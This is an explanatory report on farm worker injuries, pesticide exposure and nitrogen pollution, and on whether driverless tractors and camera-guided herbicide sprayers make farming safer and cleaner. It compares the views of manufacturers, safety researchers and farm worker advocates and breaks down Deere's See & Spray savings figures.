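# Using AI and robotics to improve farm worker safety and reduce agricultural pollution: the prospects and the record

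## Farm injuries, pesticide exposure and pollution: the background

Agriculture is among the most dangerous kinds of work, and its pesticides, fertilisers and manure pollute rivers, groundwater and air. Manufacturers now sell machines that do some of this work, such as sprayers that find weeds with cameras, drones that apply pesticide, weeding robots and driverless tractors. Many of them depend on machine learning, which is software that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. These machines can save labour, but whether they also prevent injuries to workers and keep chemicals out of the water depends on what hurts people on farms, how pesticides reach them, and which substances escape from the field.

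### How dangerous farm work is

In 2024, 475 people died from work injuries in US agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting, up from 448 the year before, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries declined in 2024* (2026). The trade news site Construction Dive, using the same data, reported a rate of 20.9 deaths per 100,000 full-time-equivalent workers (one full-time equivalent is 2,000 hours of work a year). The rate for all US workers was 3.3, according to the Bureau's *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026).

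The Bureau's category covers logging, fishing and hunting as well as farming, according to its sector profile, *Agriculture, Forestry, Fishing and Hunting*. Crop farms accounted for 188 of the 2024 deaths (*Crop Production*) and livestock farms for 124 (the Bureau's page on animal production), together about two thirds of the total. *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations* gives much higher rates for logging and fishing, at 110.4 and 88.8 deaths per 100,000 workers, but they employ few people. The rate was 19.4 for farmers, ranchers and farm managers and 19.0 for the largest group of hired farm workers, so the headline rate is a fair guide to farming itself.

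British figures show an even wider gap between farming and other work. In 2025/26, 22 workers died in agriculture, forestry and fishing in Great Britain, a provisional rate of 8.09 per 100,000 compared with 0.37 across all industries, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. Half of the workers killed were over 65. Farms are often homes too, and HSE counted another seven deaths among members of the public, three of them children. Eurostat's *Accidents at work* (2025) reports 426 deaths in the sector across the European Union in 2023, or 6.0 per 100,000 employed people, which is lower than the rates for mining (10.8) and construction (6.3). The American rate is based on hours worked and the European one on the number of people employed, so the difference between them is weak evidence about whose farms are safer.

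Worldwide figures are only estimates. The insurance news outlet Carrier Management (2024) reported that the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, estimated 330,000 deaths a year from accidents at work, about 200,000 of them in agriculture, construction, forestry and fishing, and manufacturing combined. The estimates are for 2019 (ILO, 2023). Most of the world's farm workers live in Asia and Africa, but the detailed counts come from elsewhere.

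Non-fatal injuries are far more common than deaths and much harder to count. In Britain, an estimated 3,300 of every 100,000 workers in the sector suffer one each year, against 1,870 across all industries, according to FarmingUK's *Agriculture records Britain's highest estimated workplace injury rate* (2026). The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, estimates in *Work Safety Introduction* that 90,000 injuries in the US sector needed medical attention in 2024. NIOSH, the US federal workplace safety research institute, gives a figure of only 21,020 for 2021–2022, but this covers only injuries in farm production that were serious enough to keep someone off work, and the institute warns of underreporting.

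### What injures people on farms

Transport incidents caused 272 of the 567 deaths in the Bureau's 2024 table for the farm sector and mining, more than any other cause, and about half of those 272 deaths occurred on public roads. Another 187 people died in what the Bureau calls contact incidents, in which a falling object struck them, a running machine caught or crushed them, or an animal attacked them. Falls caused 32 deaths. Mining accounted for 92 of the 567 deaths, so the table's proportions are only approximate for farming.

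Tractors kill people by overturning on slopes and ditch edges and by running them over. The power take-off, a spinning shaft that drives the implement behind the tractor, can also catch a sleeve and pull in the arm. Overturns were the leading cause of death for US farm workers between 1992 and 2009, at more than 90 a year, according to *Dairy Worker Safety and Health* (2013). A Spanish study, cited by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA) in its overview of the sector, found that overturns killed 595 people in Spain in ten years. In 91% of those deaths, the tractor had no rollover bar or the driver had not put it in its working position.

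Cattle and other large animals are the next hazard. EU-OSHA attributes 23% of fatal British farm accidents in 2019 to handling livestock. The older remedies are good pens and breeding for docility. Falls, such as those from trees or through barn roofs, kill fewer people but injure many. NIOSH attributes 29% of US farm injuries that lead to days off work to falls.

Some spaces on a farm are dangerous just to enter. Slurry in a tank gives off hydrogen sulphide, which can knock a person out within a few breaths, and flowing grain in a silo can bury someone standing on it. According to Eurostat, drowning and asphyxiation made up 6.3% of deaths in EU agriculture, forestry and fishing in 2023, more than twice the share across all industries.

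Heat and repetitive strain harm workers more slowly, and accident statistics capture them poorly. The Bureau counted 48 deaths from environmental heat across all US industries in 2024, 40 of them outdoors, but published no separate figure for farms. Strain injuries rarely kill, but they are the most common complaint in the industry. In a European survey cited by EU-OSHA, 57% of agricultural workers reported backache and 55% reported pain in the shoulders, arms or hands, more than in any other occupation.

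### Who comes into contact with pesticides, and how

Chemicals, unlike the other hazards, can harm people who never touch the machine. A pesticide product contains an active ingredient, the chemical that kills the pest, along with water and additives. Four groups are exposed to it at different points.

Mixers and loaders dilute the concentrated product and fill the sprayer's tank. They face the most intense exposure because they can be splashed with concentrate, as *Farmers' Exposure to Pesticides* (Damalas and Koutroubas, 2016) explains. Applicators, who do the spraying, handle a weaker liquid for much longer, and their total exposure can end up higher. Their exposure also depends on the equipment. A sprayer mounted directly on the tractor exposes the driver more than one on a trailer, and a hand-held wide-area nozzle exposes the user more than a narrow one. On many farms the same person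 mixes, sprays and then cleans the equipment, and the cleaning can contribute a large part of the day's exposure.

Field workers take up pesticide residues from leaves and soil when they later enter treated crops to pick, prune or weed. Damalas and Koutroubas think this exposure is often underestimated. Neighbours and workers in the next field are exposed to spray drift, the pesticide that air carries beyond the area the applicator is treating.

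Pesticides most often enter the body through the skin, and the hands and forearms usually receive the most. Researchers distinguish potential dermal exposure, the amount that would reach bare skin, from actual dermal exposure, the amount that gets through clothing and protective equipment. Workers also inhale vapour and the finest droplets. Coarse, dilute sprays pose little inhalation risk, but low-volume equipment that sprays concentrated liquid in small droplets poses more. People also swallow pesticide when they eat with unwashed hands or drink from a beverage bottle that someone has used to store it, and the eyes absorb it readily.

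The risk from a chemical depends on how toxic it is and how much of it reaches a person, so a machine can lower the risk by reducing exposure, even if the product stays the same. But the machine has to reduce exposure at the step where the worker is exposed, so a driverless sprayer does not protect the person who fills its tank.

A single large dose of pesticide can cause anything from a rash or headache to convulsions and death. Illness from small doses over many years is much harder to trace, because farm workers are often seasonal or self-employed and few have regular health checks. EU-OSHA cites French research that found lymphomas were 47% more common in male farmers and 55% more common in female farmers than in the rest of the population. Melanomas were 25% more common in male farmers and 22% more common in female farmers. The agency attributes the excess to pesticides, but they probably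 don't fully explain the melanomas, because farmers also work long hours in the sun.

### The retracted estimate of 385 million poisonings

In October 2024 the editor of *BMC Public Health* retracted the systematic review behind the estimate that pesticides unintentionally poison 385 million people a year. Campaigners, journalists and researchers have often repeated that figure. Wolfgang Boedeker, Meriel Watts, Peter Clausing and Emily Marquez published the review in the journal in December 2020. They collected national studies of how many people reported poisoning and extrapolated from them to the world.

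The editor gave two reasons in the *Retraction Note*. Some of the underlying studies had asked whether people had ever suffered pesticide poisoning, but the authors treated the answers as yearly figures. For countries where the source did not state a period, the authors assumed one year, which the editor judged unreliable. Suppose, for example, that 30 of 100 farmers have each been poisoned once in a 30-year career. The yearly figure is then about one in 100, and treating the survey result as annual would inflate it thirtyfold.

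All the authors disagreed with the retraction. In *Reply to email of 24-09-17 from Natalei Pafitis, BMC Public Health*, a letter they sent to the journal that September, Boedeker and his colleagues argued that the rates they had used were no higher than annual rates, and that the results would barely change even if the criticism were right. They rejected a claim that they had overestimated by a factor of 30 to 40, and said nobody had ever given a source for it. For France, where there may have been only figures on whether people had "ever" been poisoned, they said that leaving the country out would certainly cause an undercount, while including it might cause an overcount. They added that a person with a history of poisoning may have been poisoned more than once.

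That last point is fair, and the note gives no corrected total to show how large the error was. But the choice over France was avoidable, because the countries without annual data could have been left out and the sum presented as partial. The 385 million estimate mixes yearly and lifetime figures in unknown proportions, so it should no longer be cited as a yearly count.

Few people in Europe die from sudden poisoning at work. Eurostat attributes 1.2% of fatal accidents in EU agriculture, forestry and fishing in 2023, or about five deaths, to poisonings and infections together. Such counts omit deaths from long-term illness and the many milder poisonings that never reach a doctor. The harm is probably much greater in poorer countries, where Damalas and Koutroubas report that extensive use of older, cheaper and more toxic pesticides causes significant acute health problems. There is no reliable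 worldwide figure for non-fatal poisonings.

### What farms release into water and air

Pesticides leave a field mainly through drift and runoff. Drift carries droplets and vapour away during or soon after spraying, and it increases with stronger wind, finer droplets and higher nozzles. Runoff is slower and occurs when rain washes the chemical off the surface into ditches and streams, either dissolved in the water or stuck to soil particles. Some also seeps down to groundwater. The quantity sprayed affects both drift and runoff, and the choice of chemical also matters because active ingredients differ widely in how long they last and what they harm.

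Most of the other pollution at issue involves nitrogen. Crops need nitrogen, which farmers supply as manufactured fertiliser or manure, but the plants take up only part of it. Soil bacteria turn much of the rest into nitrate, which dissolves easily and is poorly held by most soils, so rain washes it into groundwater or rivers. High levels of nitrate in drinking water can endanger infants by reducing the oxygen their blood carries. Nitrate also feeds blooms of algae in lakes and coastal seas, and the rotting algae use up the oxygen that fish need.

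Other bacteria convert nitrate into gas where the soil is wet and short of air. Most of the gas is harmless nitrogen, but some is nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas far more powerful than carbon dioxide, weight for weight. Ammonia escapes before nitrate forms, from manure and from fertilisers such as urea. In the air it combines with other pollutants to form fine particles that people breathe in, and it also settles on land and water as unwanted nitrogen. Because these are all forms of the same nitrogen, a measure that reduces one loss can increase another. Injecting slurry into the soil, for example, cuts ammonia emissions but may raise nitrous oxide emissions. Applying less nitrogen avoids this trade-off.

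Manure is a source of all three. It contains phosphorus, which also feeds algae, and bacteria that can make people ill. A spill from a manure store can strip a stream of oxygen within hours.

### The hierarchy of controls

Safety specialists rank protective measures by how much they depend on people behaving well, in an order called the hierarchy of controls. Removing the hazard comes first. EU-OSHA gives the example of a machine that pulls weeds or kills them with a laser, so nobody has to mix herbicide. Substitution comes second, as when a grower replaces a highly toxic insecticide with a milder one. Engineering controls come third and put a barrier between the worker and the hazard. Examples are the rollover bar on a tractor and the closed transfer system, which moves pesticide from its container to the tank through a sealed connection. Work rules come fourth, such as keeping pickers out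 of a sprayed orchard until the waiting period on the label has passed. Protective clothing, such as the gloves and respirator worn to mix pesticide, comes last. Gloves can tear, and sealed overalls add to the danger from heat in summer.

The rollover bar also shows how an effective safety measure can fail to reach people. According to NIOSH, the bar can prevent 98% of deaths from tractor overturns when used with a seatbelt, but in 2006 only 59% of tractors on US farms had the bar. The driver also has to fasten the belt every time to get that protection.

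Measures near the top of the ranking can require a farm to change its whole layout. EU-OSHA describes apple growers in the United States who replanted their orchards so that pickers could work from mechanised platforms instead of ladders. Replanting cost $45,000 an acre, and the growers lost two years of apples. They expected labour costs to drop by 30–40%, and fewer falls were an additional benefit.

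### What machine learning adds to a farm machine

Much farm automation needs no machine learning. Satellite guidance has long kept tractors on straight lines, and a milking robot can follow a fixed routine. Trained models help where conditions vary too much for fixed rules. A model trained on many thousands of labelled pictures can tell a weed from a crop seedling, or a person from a fence post, in new images. Models can also predict, for example, how much nitrogen a patch of wheat will need from past yields, soil tests and weather. And they can help steer a vehicle by combining what the cameras detect with a planned route, so that it slows, turns or stops when something is in the way. Each of these uses involves a trade-off between two kinds of error. A more sensitive weed detector misses fewer weeds but sprays more bare soil, and a more sensitive tractor is more likely to stop for a child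 but also stops for more tall thistles. Designers choose the balance, and dust, low sun and uneven ground make both kinds of error more likely. Where such a system belongs in the hierarchy of controls depends on what happens after it detects something. If the machine stops itself, the model is part of an engineering control, but if it only sounds an alarm, somebody still has to hear it and act in time.

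## Three views of what farm automation can do for workers and the environment

Manufacturers, safety researchers and farm worker advocates disagree about whether farm automation will prevent injuries and pollution. Manufacturers and growers' groups expect both benefits to follow when farms buy the machines to save money. Occupational-health researchers think the benefits are possible if engineers design for them and someone measures the results. Farm worker advocates and critics of chemical-intensive farming think the machines mainly replace or control workers and keep farms dependent on chemicals. Most of the published debate is American, with some from Canada and Europe.

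### Safety and cleaner farming as by-products of profit

Manufacturers argue that farms will buy machines that save labour and chemicals, and that these machines also keep people away from hazards and reduce the pollution that leaves the field. They therefore expect farming to become safer and cleaner as sales grow, even if no buyer is aiming for that.

Bluewhite fits existing tractors with self-driving equipment. Its founder and chief executive, Ben Alfi, made the safety case for automation to the radio reporter Hammerich in *Autonomy and Worker Safety*. He said farming was at a "tipping point", with a huge need for workplaces where people "don't need to be near chemicals". Hammerich called worker safety one of the less discussed benefits of automation, which people usually attribute to the labour shortage.

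According to Growing Produce's *How Autonomous Equipment Is Keeping Farm Workers Out of Harm’s Way*, taking drivers out of the tractor seat keeps them away from drift, exhaust fumes, noise and extreme temperatures, as well as the machinery itself. Software can also adjust spraying to the weather and predict equipment failures before they cause accidents. Family members could also benefit, because children and teenagers often help on farms. The magazine reports that young workers are nearly eight times as likely to die of an injury in agriculture as in all other industries combined.

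The environmental half of the argument depends on the price of chemicals. A grower who sprays only the weeds buys less herbicide, and less of it can drift or run off. Deere, the largest American tractor maker, publishes figures for the herbicide its camera-guided sprayers save. But this financial incentive disappears once the equipment costs more than the chemicals it saves, and it gives a grower no reason to choose a milder product over a highly toxic one at the same price.

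Growers' groups add that automation improves the jobs that remain. Western Growers, the trade association for fruit and vegetable growers in the western United States, argued in *Robots on the Farm* (2023) that robots make farm work easier and can lead to better-paid jobs. Drew Ketelsen of HMC Farms in California, which uses flying robots and self-driving wheelbarrows, told the association that automation eliminates some kinds of jobs and creates others. He thought the greater danger was that growers who could not automate would switch to crops that need little labour, or give up farming, and that all their workers would then lose their jobs. Chris Rotticci of Taylor Harvesting said he aimed to improve ergonomics, for example by replacing the orchard ladder with a moving platform. In a separate reply to critics, Western Growers argued that robots take jobs that already go unfilled, because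 fewer Americans do farm work and hiring foreign workers on temporary visas is expensive and risky.

Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to make the machines safe. Henrik Lynge Jacobsen, a co-founder of the automation company AgriRobot, said in AgTechNavigator's *Autonomous vehicles* (2025) that safety concerns were among the biggest barriers to full adoption. If he is right, a maker that cannot show its tractor will stop for a person will lose sales. Deere was cautious at first. Ryan Jardon, a marketing manager there, told the farm newspaper AgUpdate in 2023 that the company had designed its driverless 8R tractor to work inside a fixed area and that it would not travel on public roads.

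The trade publication Produce Blue Book put the case more bluntly, accepting that automation would displace many fruit and vegetable pickers and adding, "That is its purpose." This is compatible with Alfi's argument, since workers who have left the field are no longer exposed to its hazards. But part of the promised safety then comes from employing fewer people, which does not protect those who stay.

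### Gains that engineers have to design for

Occupational-health researchers accept that machines can take workers out of danger. They doubt that this will happen reliably without deliberate effort, because new machines create new hazards and nobody yet collects the data that would show whether farms are getting safer. They conclude that machines must be designed for safety from the start and checked for safety in use.

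Their favourite precedent is the rollover bar. Salah Issa, who directs the agricultural safety programme at the University of Illinois, told AgUpdate that tractors became popular from the late 1800s but rollover protection was not widely used until the 1970s. "We don’t want to be introducing safety features 100 years after," he said of driverless tractors. When he worked for the US Department of Agriculture between 2018 and 2020, he looked for grants on the safety of autonomous farm machines and found none.

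Issa later helped organise SAFER AG (Safety for Emerging Robotics and Autonomous Agriculture), a series of workshops that began in November 2022. The first programme covered insurance and regulation as well as engineering (Mid-West Farm Report, 2022). More than 100 people attended, about 40% from industry, 40% from universities and only 10% from farms and advocacy groups combined. The University of Illinois later quoted Issa asking whether driverless tractors are "safer for the farmer" or bring new risks.

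Researchers have identified several possible new risks from farm automation. When a farm needs fewer workers, more of them work alone, with nobody nearby to help after an accident. OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of EU-OSHA, warns that farms may then rely on cheap remote monitoring instead of sending a second person. False alarms and breakdowns cause stress, especially when the farmer cannot repair the machine without losing the warranty. Robots working in the same place may interfere with one another, and a hacker could take control of a tractor. Cutting pesticide use can also harm workers, because they may have to do more weeding by hand, which strains the back and joints.

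People may also switch the protection off. Issa gave the example of a tractor that stops whenever its sensors detect an obstacle. The operator has to check the cause of each stop, and if the stops are frequent and pointless, the machine saves no time. The operator eventually disables the sensors, much as people disconnect the switch that cuts a mower's engine when they leave the seat. Participants at a May 2023 workshop in California raised the same concern, according to *How Do We Balance Safety and New Technology?* from the Western Center for Agricultural Health and Safety. The centre, part of the University of California, Davis, had invited robot makers, regulators and farm worker advocates. Participants concluded that engineering controls and training should reduce the temptation to override safety features. They also questioned whether a driverless machine would react to danger as quickly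 as a person.

The clearest demand for measurement comes from John Shutske, an agricultural safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines*, a presentation for California's workplace safety regulators, he called the problem a "chicken and egg" situation. Engineers normally estimate risk from past injuries, but a new machine has no injury record. Some companies instead cite the hours their machines have run without hurting anyone, which Shutske regards as only a start.

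The Center for Digital Agriculture, which hosts SAFER AG at Illinois, put the worldwide total at more than 350,000 hours of use in its announcement of the December 2024 workshop. US agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting had about one worker death per 9.6 million hours worked in 2024. By a rough calculation, if an hour of machine time carried the same risk as an hour of ordinary work, the chance of getting through 350,000 hours without a death would be about 96%. A fleet ten times as dangerous would still have roughly a 70% chance. A clean record of that length is therefore very weak evidence about the risk of death, although it would be better evidence about minor injuries if someone reliably recorded them.

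Shutske wants manufacturers to record what the machines encountered during those hours, how the safety systems responded, and how often close calls occurred. Meeting 50 people and stopping for all of them is better evidence of a machine's safety than spending 1,000 hours in an empty field. He suggests pooling the records without company names and sorting them by task and sensor type, so that researchers could compare, say, laser sensors on tilling tractors.

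Much of this remains unstudied. University of Illinois researchers reviewed more than 60 papers on the safety of automated farm machines and found that most dealt with how machines sense obstacles, while few covered risk assessment or ergonomics, Illinois Extension reported. A workshop paper, *Occupational Safety Research Needs in the Field of Robotics and Autonomous Machines* (2025), lists incident tracking and human-machine interaction among its priorities, and money and company secrecy among the obstacles.

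Comi, Becot and Bendixsen (2023), in *Automation, Climate Change, and the Future of Farm Work*, reviewed 137 articles and found no clear research on how automation affects the wellbeing of hired workers. The only studies they found of wellbeing under automation concerned farmers with milking robots. Their search probably exaggerates the gap, because it required each article to mention climate or environmental change as well as technology. It would have missed a study of robots and stress that mentioned neither kind of change, unless another article led the researchers to it. Still, few of the articles they found dealt with hired workers, who have the least say over which machines a farm buys.

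EU-OSHA's *Cobots, robots and drones* (cobots are robots that work alongside people) puts the researchers' conclusion in terms of management. It says the benefits will be limited unless farms also develop a "prevention culture", which means looking for hazards before anyone gets hurt.

Driverless farm machines are spreading before researchers have finished the safety work they wanted done first. In 2024 the SAFER AG organisers listed four areas that researchers needed to investigate "before widespread adoption", including a database of incidents. The Center for Digital Agriculture's *Safety for Emerging Robotics and Autonomous Agriculture (SAFER AG) Workshop* (2026) again lists four areas to examine before widespread adoption, including how to decide when a machine is "safe enough". The same announcement, for a meeting in November 2026, reports that driverless tractors farmed more than a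 million acres in North America in spring 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

### Machines that replace or control workers

Farm worker advocates argue that automation may leave workers worse off even when the technology could have protected them, because owners choose and buy the machines, and they want lower labour costs and more control over the work. The advocates add that workers who fear for their jobs find it hard to object when a machine is dangerous or sets too fast a pace.

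Erik Nicholson, a former vice president of the United Farm Workers union, now runs Semillero de Ideas, a non-profit that helps farm workers develop their own inventions. In CBS News' *What autonomous tech means for crops, workers who harvest them*, published in October 2024, he said workers had told him they worried about losing work to automation. Some were also afraid of working beside driverless machines but hesitated to say so in case they lost their jobs. Their hesitation also matters for the researchers' programme, because a system for reporting close calls depends on workers who feel able to report them.

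Luis Jimenez, a New York dairy worker who campaigns with the group Alianza Agrícola, told CBS News about a farm that monitors its cows for illness. He said such tools can help workers understand how the animals are doing, but they also reduce the number of people a farm needs and put more pressure on those who remain. Video cameras that track productivity add to that pressure, he said. Jimenez said bosses can use automation to make people afraid to demand their rights, since robots "are machines that don't ask for anything".

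Some research supports the complaint about monitoring. *Migrant Farmworkers' Experiences of Agricultural Technologies* (2024) used a survey and interviews in Ontario, Canada, and found that surveillance and tracking systems harmed workers' health and safety. Those systems were meant to track output, so the finding does not apply directly to a weeding robot or a driverless sprayer.

In *Making Work Worth Doing*, Nicholson (2025) uses a comparison with warehouses to explain how a machine that takes over hard work can still lead to more injuries. Nicholson quotes press reports that Amazon's robotic warehouses had higher injury rates than its traditional ones for four years running, because the company used the robots to raise production quotas. Orchards differ from warehouses, but many farm workers face similar pressure. Rotticci said the pay of his own company's harvest crews depended on piece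 rates or tiered bonuses. A platform that replaces a ladder should prevent falls, but if it also lets people pick faster for longer, it could strain more shoulders.

The advocates' historical case comes from California, where Nicholson says the mechanical tomato harvester put 88% of tomato farms out of business and eliminated more than 30,000 jobs. In *Replacing humans with machines*, Baur and Iles used archives to trace attempts to mechanise tomatoes, nuts, peaches and lettuce there between 1945 and 1980. Engineers and their supporters presented mechanisation as a contest between people and nature. Baur and Iles argue that this language hid conflicts among agribusiness, farmers and farm workers. Their cases also show that mechanisation went much further in some crops than in others, depending on biology, supply chains, money and beliefs about race and immigration. Losses like those Nicholson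 describes could therefore happen again, but not necessarily in every crop.

*Scarce, suffering, saved* (2025) calls manufacturers' promises that technology will rescue farm workers "digital saviourism". It argues that this language lets the industry avoid supporting workers directly while still relying on them to operate the machines. This criticism of motive leaves open whether the machines protect workers, since a company can exaggerate its concern for them and still sell a sprayer that reduces their exposure.

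Critics of chemical-intensive farming make a similar argument about pollution. In September 2025 the HEAL Food Alliance, an American coalition of farming, labour, health and environmental groups, published a report against precision agriculture, the use of sensors and data to vary treatment within a field. Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network's *New Report! Precision Agriculture distracts from real climate solutions* (2025) summarises HEAL's argument that pesticide and fertiliser use has risen despite decades of promoting precision agriculture. HEAL also argues that the equipment suits large single-crop farms and helps them expand at the expense of smaller, more varied ones, and that public subsidies for it mostly benefit companies such as Bayer and Deere. It wants the money spent instead on cover crops, which protect the soil between harvests, and on farms that combine trees or livestock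 with crops.

This argument is strongest on dependence. A better sprayer makes herbicide cheaper to use, and a farm that has paid for one has less reason to adopt a rotation that needs no herbicide. The argument from rising totals is weaker, because use could have risen for other reasons and might have risen further without the technology. The farming group Solutions from the Land replied within days in *New HEAL Alliance Report offers a 20th Century View of Precision Agriculture* (2025), which called HEAL's report a thinly disguised effort to promote one form of agriculture.

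The dispute could affect how public money is spent. According to Inside Climate News' *The Farming Industry Has Embraced ‘Precision Agriculture’ and AI*, a draft US farm bill in early 2026 would have counted precision agriculture as a conservation measure, with the government paying up to 90% of a farmer's costs. The article also described a report in which IPES-Food, an international panel of food researchers, argued that technology companies and agribusiness are together taking decisions away from farmers. Lim Li Ching, who co-wrote the report, accepted that new technology could be critical for producing more food, but asked who governs it and who benefits.

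Finally, the critics argue that cheaper measures get too little attention. In Europe, the Ecologic Institute's policy brief *Transitioning away from pesticide dependency* argues that varied rotations, cover crops and similar practices can reduce dependence on pesticides while sustaining yields. It attributes their slow uptake to fragmented support, a lack of suitable equipment and too little technical advice. For workers, the example is a harness that a cherry picker named Barrera designed to spare his shoulders, which contains no software and needs no change to the orchard. He told The Columbian that he no longer had pain at the end of the day, though this is one man's experience and not a trial.

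### Where the views agree

All three camps agree that farm work is too dangerous and that keeping people away from concentrated chemicals and moving machinery would make it safer. None claims that safety is the main reason farms automate. Hammerich and Western Growers both begin with the labour shortage, and OSHwiki notes that labour costs are often the reason for investments like the replanted apple orchards.

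They also agree that farm workers should help design the machines. At a robotics fair in Fresno in October 2022, Hernan Hernandez of the California Farmworker Foundation said today's workforce "knows the fields" and that he wanted more workers in the discussions so the technology would be safe. Western Growers published his words as support for automation, and Shutske quoted them to California's regulators as a reason for more careful design. Nicholson's non-profit is based on the same idea. Hernandez also said that many of the workers his foundation had asked were a bit scared of the machines, but that most believed machines would never replace them. Western Growers presents this as support for technology, but it could equally mean that the workers did not expect the technology to work very well.

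Barrera, the inventor of the harness, sounded much like a manufacturer when he told the public broadcaster NWPB (2025) that "if the worker is well, the company will do well". He had earlier told Courtney, a reporter for the fruit-growing magazine *Good Fruit Grower*, that the harness would help his co-workers work more productively and earn more. Profit and safety can go together, but the camps disagree about how often they do and what happens when they don't.

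### The factual questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can answer.

1. **Do farms use less pesticide and fertiliser?** Manufacturers count what a machine saves on the fields it treats, while critics count national totals, and both can be right. If a sprayer halved herbicide use on a twentieth of a country's cropland, the national total would fall by only 2.5%, which a bad year for weeds could easily hide. The choice of measure matters too, because a smaller volume of spray could contain a more toxic active ingredient. A research review, *Reviewing the evidence on precision agriculture and environmental sustainability* (2026), found the most evidence for fertiliser savings in grain farming and much less for other benefits.

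2. **Does workers' exposure fall, or does it move to another task?** Mixing, filling and cleaning remain when the driver is gone, and if one person looks after several machines, that person may handle more concentrate in a day than any driver did before.

3. **Do injuries fall for each worker?** US farm deaths fell from around 1,000 a year in the early 1990s to fewer than 600 in 2019, but according to *REDECA*, a review of AI in workplace safety, this was mainly because machinery had reduced the number of workers. If a farm cuts its crew from ten to five and injuries halve, fewer people get hurt but the remaining five are no safer. They could even be in more danger, if the machine does the easy work and leaves them the awkward jobs.

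4. **Do devices sold to protect workers prevent injuries?** A sensor that detects heat strain helps only if someone then stops work, and the same wristband can also record how fast its wearer picks. OSHwiki suggests that collective bargaining could make such monitoring useful to workers. Jimenez's experience suggests what it may become without bargaining.

5. **Will markets supply safety and cleaner farming?** The farm that buys a machine keeps the savings on labour and chemicals, but much of the benefit of a healthy back goes to the worker and much of the benefit of a clean river goes to people downstream. Jacobsen's point about sales applies best to dramatic failures. Shutske likewise expects a single serious incident to have a profound effect on public opinion, so manufacturers have good reason to make a tractor stop for a child. They have much less reason to prevent strain injuries, long-term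 pesticide exposure or nitrate pollution, which develop slowly and are hard to trace to any one machine.

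## Does camera-guided spraying reduce herbicide use?

Manufacturers argue that farms will pollute less because it saves them money, and sprayers that find weeds with cameras are the main test of that argument so far. Deere reports that its customers cut their use of one class of herbicide almost in half in 2025. University trials have found savings from under 5% to over 90%, depending mostly on how many weeds were in the field. Total herbicide use over a season falls by less than these percentages, and a sprayer set to save as much as possible can leave enough weeds behind to raise herbicide use again in later years.

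### How targeted spraying works

In conventional broadcast spraying, every nozzle along the sprayer's boom stays open, so the whole field gets the same dose. Targeted spraying opens nozzles only where a camera and a trained model detect a weed. Deere's version, See & Spray, has cameras along a boom up to 120 feet wide. According to John Deere (2025), they scan more than 2,500 square feet a second while the sprayer travels at up to 15 miles an hour. An onboard model classifies each plant as crop or weed.

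Detecting weeds is easier before the crop comes up, because anything green on bare soil is a weed. Iowa State University Extension's *Precision Spraying Technology* calls this "green vs. brown" detection. Once the crop has emerged, the model has to tell green weeds from green crop plants.

One of the two settings the operator chooses is sensitivity, which determines how certain the identification of a weed must be before the nozzles open. On a low setting the machine skips doubtful cases, and most of the weeds it misses are small. *Weed Population Impacts Using Targeted Herbicide Applications with See & Spray™* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) cites 11 earlier experiments in corn, cotton and soybean. Broadcast spraying hit more than 99% of pigweeds about 2 cm tall between the soybean rows, but targeted spraying at the lowest sensitivity hit only about 55%.

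The other setting is the spray buffer, the margin around each detected weed, which determines how many nozzles open and for how long. Because neighbouring nozzles overlap, a single seedling can trigger several of them and cause a patch much larger than the plant to be sprayed. Weeds scattered evenly over a field can therefore trigger spraying almost everywhere, even if they cover only a few percent of the ground. More of the field stays unsprayed when the weeds grow in clumps.

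The number of tanks matters because farmers use two kinds of herbicide. Non-residual herbicides kill weeds that have already come up. Residual herbicides stay active in the soil and stop weeds from emerging, so farmers have to spray them on ground where a camera has no weeds to detect yet. A sprayer with two tanks can broadcast the residual from one and target the non-residual from the other in a single pass. With one tank, the grower has to drive over the field twice, apply the residual only where weeds are already growing, or leave it out. The single-tank See & Spray is cheaper and more common in Arkansas, according to *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* (Lovett, 2025). John Deere (2026) announced a second-generation system for the 2027 model year that buyers can order with one tank or two.

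### What Deere's figures mean

John Deere reports that customers used See & Spray on more than five million acres in 2025 and reduced their non-residual herbicide by nearly 50% on average, saving nearly 31 million gallons of herbicide mix. Josh Ladd, the company's marketing manager, told the PNW Ag Network that those acres were in the United States and Canada. The average was higher in 2024, on just over a million acres, according to John Deere's *See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (2024). Deere described 2025 as a season of heavy weeds and frequent rain, and the roughly fivefold increase in acreage probably brought in weedier fields too.

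The figures for 2026 are less precise. Deanna Kovar, who runs Deere's worldwide farm and turf division, said on an August earnings call that customers were saving more than 50% on herbicide and using the system on significantly more acres (Farm Equipment, *Deere Reports Growth in See and Spray and Planter Technology Adoption*). About a third of the North American sprayers then on order included it.

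These are Deere's own figures, and they compare what customers sprayed with a hypothetical broadcast application. That comparison is fair if the farmer would otherwise have sprayed the whole field, but it overstates the savings if the farmer would have skipped a weed-free field. Deere calculated its 2024 volume by assuming 15 gallons an acre. Customers also chose to buy the machine and decided which fields to use it on, so their average may not apply to other farms.

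The saving of 31 million gallons, or about 6.2 gallons an acre, is nearly all water, so it is a poor measure of the herbicide saved. In the experiment by Avent and colleagues, the sprayer applied 140 litres per hectare (15 gallons an acre), and non-residual active ingredients made up between 0.5% and 1.3% of the spray by weight. If Deere's customers sprayed similar mixes, the 31 million gallons contained roughly 550 to 1,500 tonnes of active ingredient, which is still a substantial amount.

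Halving non-residual herbicide cuts a field's total herbicide use by less than 50% if the field also receives residual herbicide. In the Arkansas herbicide programme, a fully broadcast plot received 6,170 grams of active ingredient per hectare over the season, in one spray at planting and two after the crop was up. Almost half of this, 3,020 grams, was residual herbicide. Another 2,434 grams was glufosinate and glyphosate, the non-residual herbicides in the two later sprays. Halving those two would save 1,217 grams, or about 20% of the season's total. Also halving the paraquat used to kill weeds at planting would bring the cut to about 26%. The proportions differ from farm to farm, and on a farm that used only glyphosate the season's cut could come close to 50%.

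### Why savings range from 5% to 90%

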